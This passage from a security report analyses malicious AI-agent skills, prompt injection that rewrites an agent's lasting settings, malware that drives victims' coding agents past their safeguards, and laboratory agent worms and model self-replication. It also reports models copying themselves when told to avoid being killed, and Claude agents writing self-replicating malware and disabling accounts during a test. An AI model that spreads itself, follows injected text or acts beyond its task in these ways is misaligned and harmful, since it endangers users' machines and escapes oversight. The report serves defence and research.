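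This method is good for gathering examples but cannot be used to measure how common an attack is. Searching the accounts of known attackers turns up more of the same attacks, and two accounts had published 81% of the collection. The 86.3% figure therefore reflects the habits of a few prolific publishers more than the range of what attackers do.

| Researchers | Where they looked | Confirmed malicious | Share |
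|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Two registries listing skills on GitHub, January 2026 | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, early February 2026 | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
| Koi | All of ClawHub, first audit | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi | ClawHub, by 16 February 2026 | 824 of over 10,700 | Under 8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Reported ClawHub skills and others related to them | 703 | Cannot be calculated |

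Malicious skills were about 75 times as common in the third row as in the first. The registries in the January study listed skills from all over GitHub, while ClawHub was a young marketplace in the middle of a poisoning campaign, so the difference can't be read as growth over those few weeks. The counts also overlap, and adding them together would count many skills twice. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* reports 386 skills that attackers published between 31 January and 2 February, all using a control server that also appears in Koi's findings.

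Bulk uploads distort the percentages further. One actor produced 85 of the 157 skills in the January study by using the same template to imitate 85 different brands. A publisher like this could quickly double a marketplace's share of malicious skills without reaching any more victims.

None of these percentages measures how likely a user is to install a malicious skill, which matters more to that user. In February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reported no critical problems in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but by July the Paperclip imitations were trending on the same site. ClawHub began screening skills after the February reports, but Unit 42 still found five malicious ones that the screening had not blocked by May.

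These studies also counted only skills, so they give no idea of how many malicious tool servers there are.

### Why installation counts mislead

The Paperclip imitations had accumulated more than 1.7 million installations by 2 August 2026. The number of people affected is probably far smaller, because the registry counts installations rather than users and Zenity Labs added up the counters of the whole family.

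Several of the skills had installation counts close to 300,000. One likely explanation is that people installed the whole family together. If so, the total includes the same installations about six times. Even 300,000 may include automated and repeated installations. Anyone who installed the skills before 11 July first received clean files. Zenity's researchers say they do not know how many victims there were.

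Attackers may also inflate the numbers deliberately. One of the imitations already showed 2,264 installations when it first appeared in the registry's records, three days after the attacker had copied the code, which is quick for an unknown publisher. In a January demonstration that MITRE examined, researchers exploited flaws in ClawHub's programming interface to make their own poisoned skill look trustworthy. The skill recorded more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but it is unclear how many came from real users.

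A false download count can still attract real victims, because people assume others have checked a popular skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues advise against relying on popularity because they saw many malicious skills reach significant download counts before being removed.

### How text can change an agent's lasting settings

An attacker can also take over an agent without an add-on, by getting it to read hostile text. The effect may end with the task if the agent saves nothing, but it is much harder to undo if the text leads the agent to change its settings or write to its memory.

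Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* demonstrates this with an employee who has connected OpenClaw to the company's Slack and Google Workspace accounts and asks it to work with a document. The document begins with normal business text, but the researchers have hidden instructions further down. OpenClaw follows these instructions and adds a chat connection to an account the researchers control. It then accepts messages from that account as though they came from its owner.

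The researchers used the new connection to find files on the computer, send out their contents and delete the originals. Next they altered SOUL.md, a file that describes the agent's character and limits and that OpenClaw loads in every interaction. They also had the agent create a Windows scheduled task that kept rewriting the file, so that the agent would collect new instructions from their server. Finally, they had it install a conventional remote-control program.

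Every step of the attack used a feature that OpenClaw offers its owner, so the attack needed no software flaw. The researchers demonstrated it but reported no success rate, and it would have failed at the start if the model had recognised the hidden instructions. But after the first change went through, the researchers no longer needed the document.

Deleting the document would therefore have achieved nothing. Removing the chat connection would have left the altered file influencing the agent, and if the owner had cleaned the file, the scheduled task would have altered it again. Uninstalling OpenClaw would have left the remote-control program in place. An owner who finds one of these changes may reasonably think the problem is solved, although the attacker can still get in.

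MITRE's February 2026 investigation covers four OpenClaw cases that occurred within ten days. Besides the poisoned skill and HiddenLayer's hostile web page, it includes a researcher's discovery of hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that their owners had exposed to anyone on the internet. Without any trickery, the researcher could read the credentials of connected services from the configuration file and give the agent orders through its chat window. This access gave the researcher full control of the container in which the agent ran.

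In the remaining case, a researcher showed that an owner could lose control of the agent by clicking a malicious link. The linked page connected to the Gateway through the owner's browser and changed the agent's settings. It could then turn off requests for confirmation and run commands outside the sandbox. Restricting the Gateway to connections from the same machine would not have stopped the attack, because the browser was on that machine. The attack depended on a software flaw, which makes it easier to fix than the one Zenity demonstrated.

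Poisoned memory may be harder to spot than a changed setting, because an agent's notes are supposed to change. Suppose a web page leads an agent to note that its owner has approved a bank account, and weeks later the agent reads that note while paying a bill. Because OpenClaw stored all its notes the same way, nothing would show that the information came from a stranger. MITRE also found that OpenClaw required no approval for destructive actions, even when old, untrusted notes had influenced them. MITRE lists memory poisoning as demonstrated by researchers rather than seen in real attacks.

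Real malicious skills have made lasting changes to an agent's settings. Guo and colleagues describe one that posed as a tool for setting up new projects. It added to Claude Code's settings a command that ran at the start of every session. The command fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the owner never used the skill again. Two other skills tried to rewrite the agent's purpose so that it would serve their author and recruit other agents.

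Unit 42 reported that some skills on ClawHub posed as automatic updaters and scheduled a job that stayed in contact with the attacker's server. Removing the skill did not stop the job. In August, Zenity (2026) announced that it had found dozens more malicious skills, some designed to alter an agent's configuration.

Only 12 of the 703 skills that Guo and colleagues collected mainly targeted the agent's goals, identity or instructions. Attackers seem to prefer ordinary theft, but attacks on the agent itself could be more common than in this collection, because it started from public reports and a password stealer is easier to recognise than a few misleading sentences.

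### Intruders who used the victim's own AI tools

An intruder who can already run code on a computer can start the owner's agent and give it a task. Attackers did this in August 2025 through Nx, a tool for building and testing software. Nx was normally downloaded 4.6 million times a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). As with Cline, this is not the number of victims.

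The first malicious version appeared on npm on 26 August, and seven more followed by the end of the next day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*. The attackers were after GitHub and npm tokens, other login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware in the Nx Malicious Package* explains that the install script also tried to start Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon's Q with settings that bypassed their safeguards, and to use them to search the computer for sensitive files.

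The malware then posted the stolen secrets in public GitHub repositories, as Orca Security's *s1ngularity Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports. Anyone who found those repositories could therefore read the secrets, not just the original attackers. Orca calls this the first known supply-chain attack to look for AI tools on developers' machines, while Gooding and colleagues call it one of the first.

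The victims' agents let the attackers describe the files they wanted in general terms instead of listing every possible location. The agents did not give the attackers access to anything more, because the install script already had the user's permissions before it called any AI tool.

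## Can an agent install itself on further machines?

In laboratory experiments, researchers have made agents spread from one computer to another in two ways. The first is to pass only text between agents that people already run. An infected agent posts a message or recommends a skill that contains instructions, and the next agent saves those instructions and later sends them on.

The other way is for an agent to break into a machine that may have no AI software on it, copy its own program there and start it. In some experiments the agent also copies its model.

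Both are computer worms, like Shai-Hulud, but with an agent in place of a fixed script.

### Text that passes from agent to agent

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, tested how hostile text spreads among unmodified copies of OpenClaw. They infected one agent by hand and let the agents spread the text from there. A trial counted as a success only if the next agent wrote the text into the file of standing instructions that it loads at every start, carried out the attacker's task after a restart, and passed the text on during an ordinary conversation.

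All three happened in 63% of 2,250 trials. Success rates varied widely by model, from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. They also varied widely by route, at 82% for recommending a malicious skill, 55% for a direct message and 51% for a link to a web page.

Allowing an infected agent up to three attempts raised its success rate against DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%. A model that usually refuses is therefore weak protection if the infected agent can keep asking.

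The researchers also tested how far the text would travel through chains of up to five agents. It got furthest through skills, averaging 4.8 hops, because every agent received the same file. When each agent had to repeat the text itself, the average fell to 3.0 because the agents paraphrased the instructions, making them vaguer each time.

Zhang and colleagues then used a model to estimate how the infection would spread among 40,000 agents if each dealt with five others per round. Early on, the number of new infections per infected agent is the number of contacts times the success rate. Even for Kimi-K2.5, that is 5 × 0.40, or two per round. In the model, the share of infected agents settled at 95% or more if owners cleaned up 5% of infected agents each round, and between 37% and 58% if they cleaned up half.

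These are calculations from laboratory success rates, and nobody has observed such an outbreak. The results depend heavily on the assumption of five contacts. With one contact per round and half the infections cleaned up, the calculated outbreak died out. OpenClaw's default barriers to strangers' messages would also limit contact. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real chat channels, where the agent has other messages to attend to and a person may notice an odd request.

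Agents other than OpenClaw have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to Hermes Agent and succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, although Hermes scans skills before installing them. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) spread text through three agent programs, which they did not name because the developers were still working on fixes. A single message could start a chain of three hops, and one chain crossed between two of the programs. The agents passed the text on during scheduled check-ins, so nobody had to do anything after the first message.

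Zha and Wang give no success rates for these chains. They compared only two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both complied every time, and both were old by 2026. The study is good evidence that the text can pass between programs, but AgentWorm is a better guide to how often attempts succeed.

### Stopping the text

Warnings in an agent's own instructions helped only partly. Across four models, the strictest warnings Zhang and colleagues found in public use cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. The hostile text was often already in the same file as the warning, and the model treated both as equally authoritative.

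Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped the attacker's task completely, but the agents still saved the text and passed it on almost as often as before. An owner who looked only for suspicious commands would have missed that the agent was spreading the text to others.

OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the spread. It kept file changes in a temporary container and discarded them when the session ended, so the text never reached the agent's real instructions. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw settings files on GitHub, and none had the sandbox switched on. Most were templates and backups rather than active installations, so the share of all owners who use the sandbox could be different.

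Zha and Wang built a defence to prevent a sequence in which untrusted text enters a file, an agent reads the file, and the agent then takes a risky action, such as sending a message, running a command or changing saved instructions. The defence blocks an agent from reading such a file while the agent can still take risky actions. An agent that has to read something from outside, such as a web page, loses the ability to take those actions afterwards. The defence also locks the main settings and limits what can enter long-term memory.

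This blocked every attack chain the researchers had demonstrated, but they tested it on only one of the three programs. They also prove that no such chain can be completed if the software intercepts every relevant read and correctly labels everything an outsider has influenced. Those conditions would be hard to meet in a real product.

The defence could also be inconvenient. Zha and Wang say that ordinary work continued, but they give no figures for delays or failed tasks. Taken literally, their rules mean that an agent that had just read a stranger's email could not reply until something outside the model cleared it.

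### Agents that copy a model to another machine

A model's weights are the files of numbers it learned in training, and whoever has them can run the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, tested whether agents could install a set of weights on a machine they had broken into. Each agent had to find a planted flaw in a web application, take over the server behind it, copy a model and harness there, and start them. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered a request.

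The success rate rose from 6% of attempts with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Opus 4 could already take full control of the server, and did so in all 36 runs, but it got only two copies working. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore in moving and starting the model.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
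|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues excluded refusals from their success rates because they wanted to measure ability. Excluding them more than doubles the rate for GPT-5.4. The rate that includes refusals is closer to what an attacker would get by simply asking. For the Qwen models, the rate without refusals is more relevant, because an attacker can download the weights and train the refusals away.

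The researchers gave the Claude and GPT agents the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install, because the commercial models' own weights stay on their companies' servers. The 81% therefore measures how well Opus 4.6 installs another company's model. The new copy would have only Qwen's abilities, and Qwen managed the same task in only 19% of attempts, so an outbreak that Opus started would probably slow down after the first step.

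In the study's longest demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. The model copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different planted flaw each time. Each new copy attacked the next machine without human help, until the researchers ended the experiment. If each hop had a one-in-three chance of success, only about one chain in 27 would get that far, so the result is better evidence that a chain is possible than that it is likely.

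### A week in an isolated network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested an agent that had to find its own targets, whereas the agents in the Palisade study had the address of their next target. They released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each time. The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU).

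On average, the agent gained administrator control of 23.1 machines (70% of the network) and started copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). The paper also states that the agent exploited 73.8% of the network, which looks like a mistake, since 73.8% is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses the agent had identified.

Only 44% of individual attacks worked, and most failures came from faulty code rather than a bad plan. The agent compensated by copying itself, since each new copy could try again where another had failed. It also exploited weaknesses published after its model was trained. Given the public descriptions, it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts to take over the three machines with such weaknesses.

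In these 15 runs, every copy used a model running on a shared pool of GPUs instead of setting up its own, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs for all their experiments. They tested the setup separately, and the agent installed and started both the model and its own software in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The claim that the worm can sustain itself therefore combines the results of two experiments. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the GPUs may have made the spread look faster than it would be from a single infected GPU.

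### How far the results apply to real networks

In both studies, the researchers planted the weaknesses. Every machine in the 33-host network had at least one and could reach all the others. The Palisade targets were easier because each web application held login details for its own server, which real ones seldom do. The flaws were of common kinds, so the success rates help show what happens once an agent finds a vulnerable machine, but they give little idea of how many it would find among well-maintained machines.

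Guan and colleagues also installed no antivirus software or active monitoring on the networks, and they deliberately gave the agent no means of hiding. The agent needed about five days to reach half the network, because the model had to reason through hundreds of steps for each target. WannaCry, a conventional worm, hit hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017. Five days gives a security team plenty of time to respond, but only if it is monitoring the network. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

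The model's size is another obstacle. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B take up about 119 gigabytes, and experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving so much data around a monitored network would look suspicious. One of them thinks a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly copy itself at all. The receiving machine also needs suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues think the difficulty of finding such servers that are both reachable and poorly protected is probably the main thing preventing this kind of spread today.

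The objection is strong for the largest models but weaker for small ones. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one data-centre GPU, and it did better in the tests than the larger Qwen model. Not every infected machine needs its own model, either. Only five of the 33 machines in the Guan network counted as having GPUs, and copies of the agent on the others sent their queries to models running elsewhere. A large transfer would also be less conspicuous at a company that develops AI, because such companies routinely move files of this size.

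The hardware requirement may also shrink. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap household devices. A model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that the researchers also split a program across 15 Android TV boxes so that each did a little of the work.

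Zhou and Freeman found that models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger GLM-5.2 completed the whole process in simplified tests. If small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Even then, such a worm would spread slowly, because the number of infected devices might take days to double. But people rarely update their television boxes, and few would notice an infection.

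### Why a provider could not switch it off

An agent that runs an open-weight model on an infected machine doesn't need an API key or account that a company could cancel. Its requests stay on the victims' computers, so no company can filter them, and the developer that published the weights cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If one infected GPU goes offline, the other copies of the agent can send their requests to another. Guan and colleagues conclude that even perfect controls at the AI companies would not stop such a worm.

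That leaves the work to the people who run the machines. They can still fix the weaknesses, disconnect infected computers and divide the network so that one machine cannot reach all the rest. But they would have to remove every copy, because a surviving one could infect the repaired machines again.

Hostile text that spreads among OpenClaw agents is easier for a provider to disrupt, because most of those agents call a hosted model. *Personality self replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, discusses how an OpenClaw-style agent might copy only the files that make up its "personality", not the huge model weights. This would make it far easier to move, but if it relied on a hosted model, it too would depend on an account that someone can close.

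### Following an instruction or acting unprompted

In all of these experiments, a person told the agent to spread or wrote the text that did. The experiments therefore measure capability (what an agent can do if it tries), not tendency (whether it would try without being told), and a high score on one is weak evidence about the other. Capability alone is enough to make criminal use a concern, because a criminal would tell the agent to spread.

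The evidence is mixed on whether models tend to copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although measured capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study by Xudong Pan of Fudan University and his colleagues in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Nobody had told those models to replicate, but copying is a fairly obvious way to follow an instruction to survive.

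A test that Anthropic ran in 2026 came closer to unprompted behaviour. It was part of the research in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). According to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*, the researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite a shared program, each in a different programming language. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* adds that the agents did not know about one another. When they noticed something interfering with their work, they wrote self-replicating malware to attack it, within four hours. They also shut down one another's programs and disabled user accounts.

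This is the most worrying of the results on tendency because the assignment was ordinary programming. But the researchers had set up the conflict, and the agents used the malware to finish their assigned job, not to install their own model on new machines. The result suggests that an agent may use worm-like methods when they help with its task, which is different from having a lasting goal of spreading.

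### Outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of either kind of agent worm spreading outside an experiment. The closest cases each lack some feature of such a worm. Shai-Hulud spreads by itself, but through a script rather than an agent. Carbonato puts an agent on the servers it breaks into, but human operators direct the work. Two of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected tried to recruit other agents, but there is no public sign that they started a chain of infections.

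The lack of reports is better evidence that agents aren't copying their models than that they aren't spreading text, because large downloads and busy GPUs leave traces that an administrator could find. A chat message in which one agent recommends a skill to another looks like normal use, so a small outbreak could go unnoticed.

Attackers may also have little need for an agent that copies itself. They can ask a model to help write a conventional worm, which is small, fast and needs no GPU on the victim's machine. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* includes a 2025 pilot survey of security experts and forecasters. Respondents considered a scenario in which AI let many moderately skilled attackers write top-quality exploits, the code that takes advantage of software flaws. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage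 in 2026 roughly tripled.

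## How well do publishing and installation controls work?

A malicious release can run on a computer only after someone publishes it and a package manager, the program that fetches and installs packages, selects that version. Defenders can intervene at both stages. *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) describes how GitHub, which owns npm, changed many of its defaults between March and July 2026. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026), Ose and Steindler, both GitHub engineers, see no single fix because these attacks combine several weaknesses. Skill marketplaces have a harder job than package registries because they have to judge instructions as well as code.

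### Protecting the jobs that publish

The build pipeline is the earliest place to stop an attack. A job that reads text from strangers should not hold publishing secrets or be able to leave files where a release job will load them. Project owners can make these changes themselves, as Cline did after its incident, but many don't know that the two jobs share anything.

GitHub has made part of this automatic. InfoQ reports that jobs started by untrusted events can now read the shared build cache but can't write to it. GitHub also changed the standard component that copies a project's code into a job. When an outsider's action starts the job in one of the ways attackers commonly exploit, the component now doesn't fetch the outsider's code unless the project's owners have turned this protection off. The change also applies to projects that were set to use an older version of the component.

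These defaults keep strangers away from secrets. They do much less against an attacker who has taken over a maintainer's account.

### Trusted publishing and the tokens it replaces

With trusted publishing, a maintainer specifies in npm's settings which repository and workflow file may release a package. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. npm checks the statement against these settings and issues a credential that expires within minutes. An intruder who gets into the pipeline at any other time finds no publishing token to steal.

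But according to npm, the registry still accepts stored tokens and manual releases alongside trusted publishing. Maintainers can disallow tokens with a separate setting, which npm strongly recommends but doesn't require.

Until September 2026, an npm package could have only one trusted publishing configuration, which was awkward for projects that released test and ordinary versions from different jobs. GitHub acknowledges in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) that maintainers had to find workarounds or keep a long-lived token for whatever the single configuration didn't cover.

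npm is gradually making stored tokens less useful to a thief. Since October 2025, new tokens that can publish have lasted seven days by default and 90 at most, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). Around January 2027, tokens that skip the second login check will lose the power to publish directly, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). They will still be able to stage a version, meaning upload it for a maintainer to approve with a second login check. Maintainers can already choose staged publishing, and npm now requires a malware scan to finish before anyone can approve a staged version.

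Until then, a maintainer who suspects theft has to revoke the token and, as Cline learned, test that it has really stopped working.

Trusted publishing also leads attackers to target the build job instead of the token. On 1 June 2026, attackers published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with the Miasma worm inside. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* explains that they used a compromised maintainer account to add a counterfeit release job to short-lived side branches of the project. The protection on the main branch didn't stop them because they never touched that branch. npm accepted the releases because its required settings specify a repository and a job file, but no branch. A maintainer can add a protected environment, which requires someone to approve the job before it publishes, but this is optional.

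*Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid trusted-publishing records that September. In guidance that seems to date from late 2025, the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, did not yet recommend trusted publishing for high-value packages. It cited gaps in the login checks and a setup process that could fail over small naming differences. Staged publishing has since partly closed the gaps in the login checks, but the Red Hat attack suggests the foundation was right to be cautious.

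### The October 2026 flaw

In October 2026 the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that let an outsider use someone else's trusted publishing configuration without stealing anything. npm had recorded the approved repository by name rather than by the permanent number GitHub gives every repository. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, its old name could become available. A stranger could then register that name, add a job file with the expected filename and get permission to publish the package.

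*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Together they had more than a million downloads a month, an average of only several hundred per package. Bloom's researchers carried out the whole attack on their own package, and the release came with a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. The researchers don't know whether criminals ever used the flaw.

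GitHub confirmed the report on 9 June, three days after Bloom sent it, but didn't announce a fix until 2 October. A new configuration now expires after 48 hours unless the project publishes through it, and the first release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity.

Zorz notes that GitHub has not said whether it also secured configurations that had published before the change. This seems less worrying because The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm already relied on the permanent number once a repository had published a version, so the flaw affected only unused configurations.

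Bloom argues that AI agents make such flaws more dangerous. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages. This illustrates how the weakness could reach an agent, but it is not evidence of an attack, because an exposed package has not necessarily been hijacked and Bloom sells security products.

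### What an attestation can tell an installer

npm creates a provenance attestation automatically when a project uses trusted publishing to release a public package from a public repository. The attestation records where the package came from but does not show that the code is safe, as the TanStack and Red Hat packages demonstrated.

A missing attestation can be a better warning. If every earlier version had one and the newest doesn't, someone may have published it with a stolen token. But npm installs that version anyway. Plate thinks developers could realistically check for themselves only the packages they choose directly, which are a small fraction of the hundreds or thousands a project may download.

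A package manager can do the checking instead. pnpm, an alternative to npm that uses the same registry, has an optional policy that refuses to install a version with weaker publishing evidence than earlier ones. The policy can also block a legitimate release from a maintainer who has changed build systems, so users can exempt particular versions.

### Blocking install scripts

Almost every worm and credential stealer that reached npm after late 2025 ran during installation, according to *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (Gooding, 2026). Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, no longer runs the install scripts of a project's dependencies unless the developer approves them. It also blocks a route that Miasma used, in which a small build file made npm run code even though the package listed no install script.

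GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains that developers can list the packages whose scripts await approval, then allow or refuse each one. npm's *Config* states that an approval covers only one exact version by default, so a later release needs its own approval.

npm was late to make this change. The technical blog stephane-robert.info dates pnpm's version of it to January 2025, and notes that Bun, another package manager, runs scripts only for packages on a trusted list. Older versions of npm still run scripts by default. Gooding reports that npm's developers hoped to bring version 12 to existing releases of Node.js, the software that many people get npm with.

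Blocking unapproved installation scripts stops some legitimate packages from working. The image library sharp needs approval to install fully, and so do browser-testing tools such as Playwright, which download large files during installation. npm skips an unapproved script with a warning and completes the installation, so the program may fail only when it needs the missing part. npm's developers gave advance warnings in version 11.16, and package authors can avoid the problem by supplying ready-built files.

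Developers also have limited information when they approve a script. npm displays the command a script will run but not what the command does, such as which files it reads or whether it contacts a server. A developer with a broken build may approve the script just to get on with their work, and a coding agent that is free to run commands could do the same.

An attacker can also put the malicious code in the package itself instead of an install script. The code then runs after installation, as it did in the hijacked releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework.

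### Waiting and pinning

Security companies find most malicious releases within hours, so a package manager can avoid many of them by ignoring versions that are less than a day old. pnpm waits one day by default, according to its *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. npm has a similar setting, but it is off by default. Yarn has one too, as mcollina explains in *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*, and the University of Cambridge's *Use package managers securely* instructs its developers to set it to three days. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates automatically, now also waits three days.

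The wait also delays security fixes. If it blocks a fix that npm's repair command would otherwise install, npm keeps the vulnerable version, warns the user and reports a failure. The user can exempt a package from the wait. pnpm (2025) published the experience of a newsroom that found the trade-off acceptable because its developers were not always on the latest versions anyway and could exempt an urgent fix after reviewing it. Exemptions help only if somebody is watching for urgent fixes, which matters more now that attackers have used agents to turn a published fix into a working attack.

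Some developers objected to the whole approach of waiting before installing new releases. In a forum discussion that InfoQ summarises, one called it "the lowest tech solution to a technological problem". Another replied that a delay gives scanners time to work and doesn't depend on detection rules keeping up with attackers' disguises. Scanners can examine a release without installing it on a real user's machine, which also addresses the worry that nobody will discover the malware if everyone waits.

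A third commenter wanted package authors to sign their releases with their own keys, and said npm had rejected the idea for a decade. He had bought the expired email domain of a package's only author for eight dollars. He could then have reset the author's password and sent code to roughly 70,000 companies. npm now stops influential accounts from publishing for 72 hours after an email change, but he thought such a delay would not have helped in his case.

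The reply was that Linux distributions, which do sign packages, are safe mostly because few people can publish to them and updates go out after a delay. A compromised build system will also sign whatever it builds. Signatures would probably help against a stolen registry token if the author kept the signing key elsewhere. They would have done little against the Red Hat attack if the release job had held the key.

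Pinning means fixing a package at an exact version. By default, npm records a range instead, so a project that asks for version 1.2.3 may also accept 1.3.0. A lock file limits this by recording the exact versions a project last installed. Neither a pin nor a lock file helps someone installing a package for the first time, and both keep old flaws in place until somebody updates. An agent told to repair a broken build may rebuild the lock file and bring in new versions that nobody has reviewed.

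### Testing the controls on the Cline release

The unauthorised Cline release of February 2026 is a good test of these controls because its attack path is fairly well known, although the token theft remains unconfirmed.

| Control | Situation in February 2026 | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only cache for untrusted jobs | Not yet GitHub's default | Would probably have prevented the theft of the token |
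| Trusted publishing | In use, but npm still accepted a token | None, but it would have prevented the release if Cline had disallowed tokens |
| Confirming that the token no longer worked | Possible, but Cline relied on a misleading list | Would have prevented the release |
| Staged publishing | Not yet available | Would have prevented it if tokens could only stage a version |
| Provenance attestation | Visibly missing | None in npm, but pnpm's optional policy would have refused the version |
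| Blocking install scripts | Default in pnpm, optional in npm | Would have kept OpenClaw off the machine |
| One-day wait | Optional | Would have prevented most installations |
| Pinned version | Up to each user | Protected people who stayed on an older version |
| Scanning | A security company noticed after 14 minutes | Did not stop installation, but could have shortened the exposure to minutes |

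The first row assumes that GitHub treats a job started by a stranger's bug report as untrusted. If so, the intruder could still have manipulated Cline's bot but would have needed another way to reach the release job.

A shorter-lived token might also have prevented the release on 17 February. A seven-day token stolen before Cline removed the bot on 9 February would have expired by 16 February, but a token with the maximum 90-day lifetime could still have worked. Many maintainers probably choose a longer period than seven days for automatic nightly releases, because otherwise someone has to replace the token every week.

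Blocking install scripts would have stopped this release, because its only harmful change was the new script. Cline had no install script before, so nobody would have already approved one. But an intruder who expected this defence could have changed Cline's program to install OpenClaw the first time someone ran it.

The one-day wait has a small gap. Version 2.3.0 would have become old enough to install at 3:26 a.m. on 18 February, about eight hours before its clean replacement did. The maintainers had deprecated the bad version but not removed it, so a package manager might still have chosen it during those hours unless it was designed to avoid deprecated versions. A wait therefore works best when the registry removes a bad release promptly.

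Whether Cline's version was pinned would have depended on how people used it. A project that listed version 2.2.3 in npm's usual way would have allowed an update to 2.3.0. Someone who installed the command-line program without naming a version would have received the newest one.

A scanner looking only for malware might have passed the release, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Plate says his company's system flagged the release by comparing it with the previous version, which revealed the warning signs that Likhith also describes, such as the missing attestation. npm could have used those signs to hold the release until a maintainer confirmed it, though this practice would also delay some legitimate releases.

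Cline could have prevented the release by disallowing tokens or by trying the old one to confirm that it no longer worked. Both measures were already available and free. The protections for Cline's users mostly depended on settings that few of them had reason to change before the attack.

### How well skill scanners perform

ClawHub checks each skill with VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus engines. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) explains that ClawHub first looks up the skill's digital fingerprint. If VirusTotal has no match, ClawHub uploads the skill for further analysis, which includes Code Insight. ClawHub rescans all active skills every day.

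When scanning began in February 2026, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would automatically approve skills with a benign scan result, block downloads of malicious ones, and keep suspicious ones available with a warning.

ClawHub adds a review that reads a skill without running it. The review's page for the documentation skill *OpenClaw Docs* includes a rating of "suspicious", partly because the documentation explains how to run custom code inside the Gateway. The observation is accurate, but users who see such warnings on ordinary documentation may learn to ignore them.

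The scan can also miss a skill that links to malware hosted elsewhere, as OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* found in one campaign. Scanning daily doesn't solve this if the scanner never follows the link.

Scanners can be compared by precision, the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags. Guo and colleagues tested nine skill scanners, some in more than one configuration, on their MalSkillBench collection. The collection has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular skills presumed to be benign.

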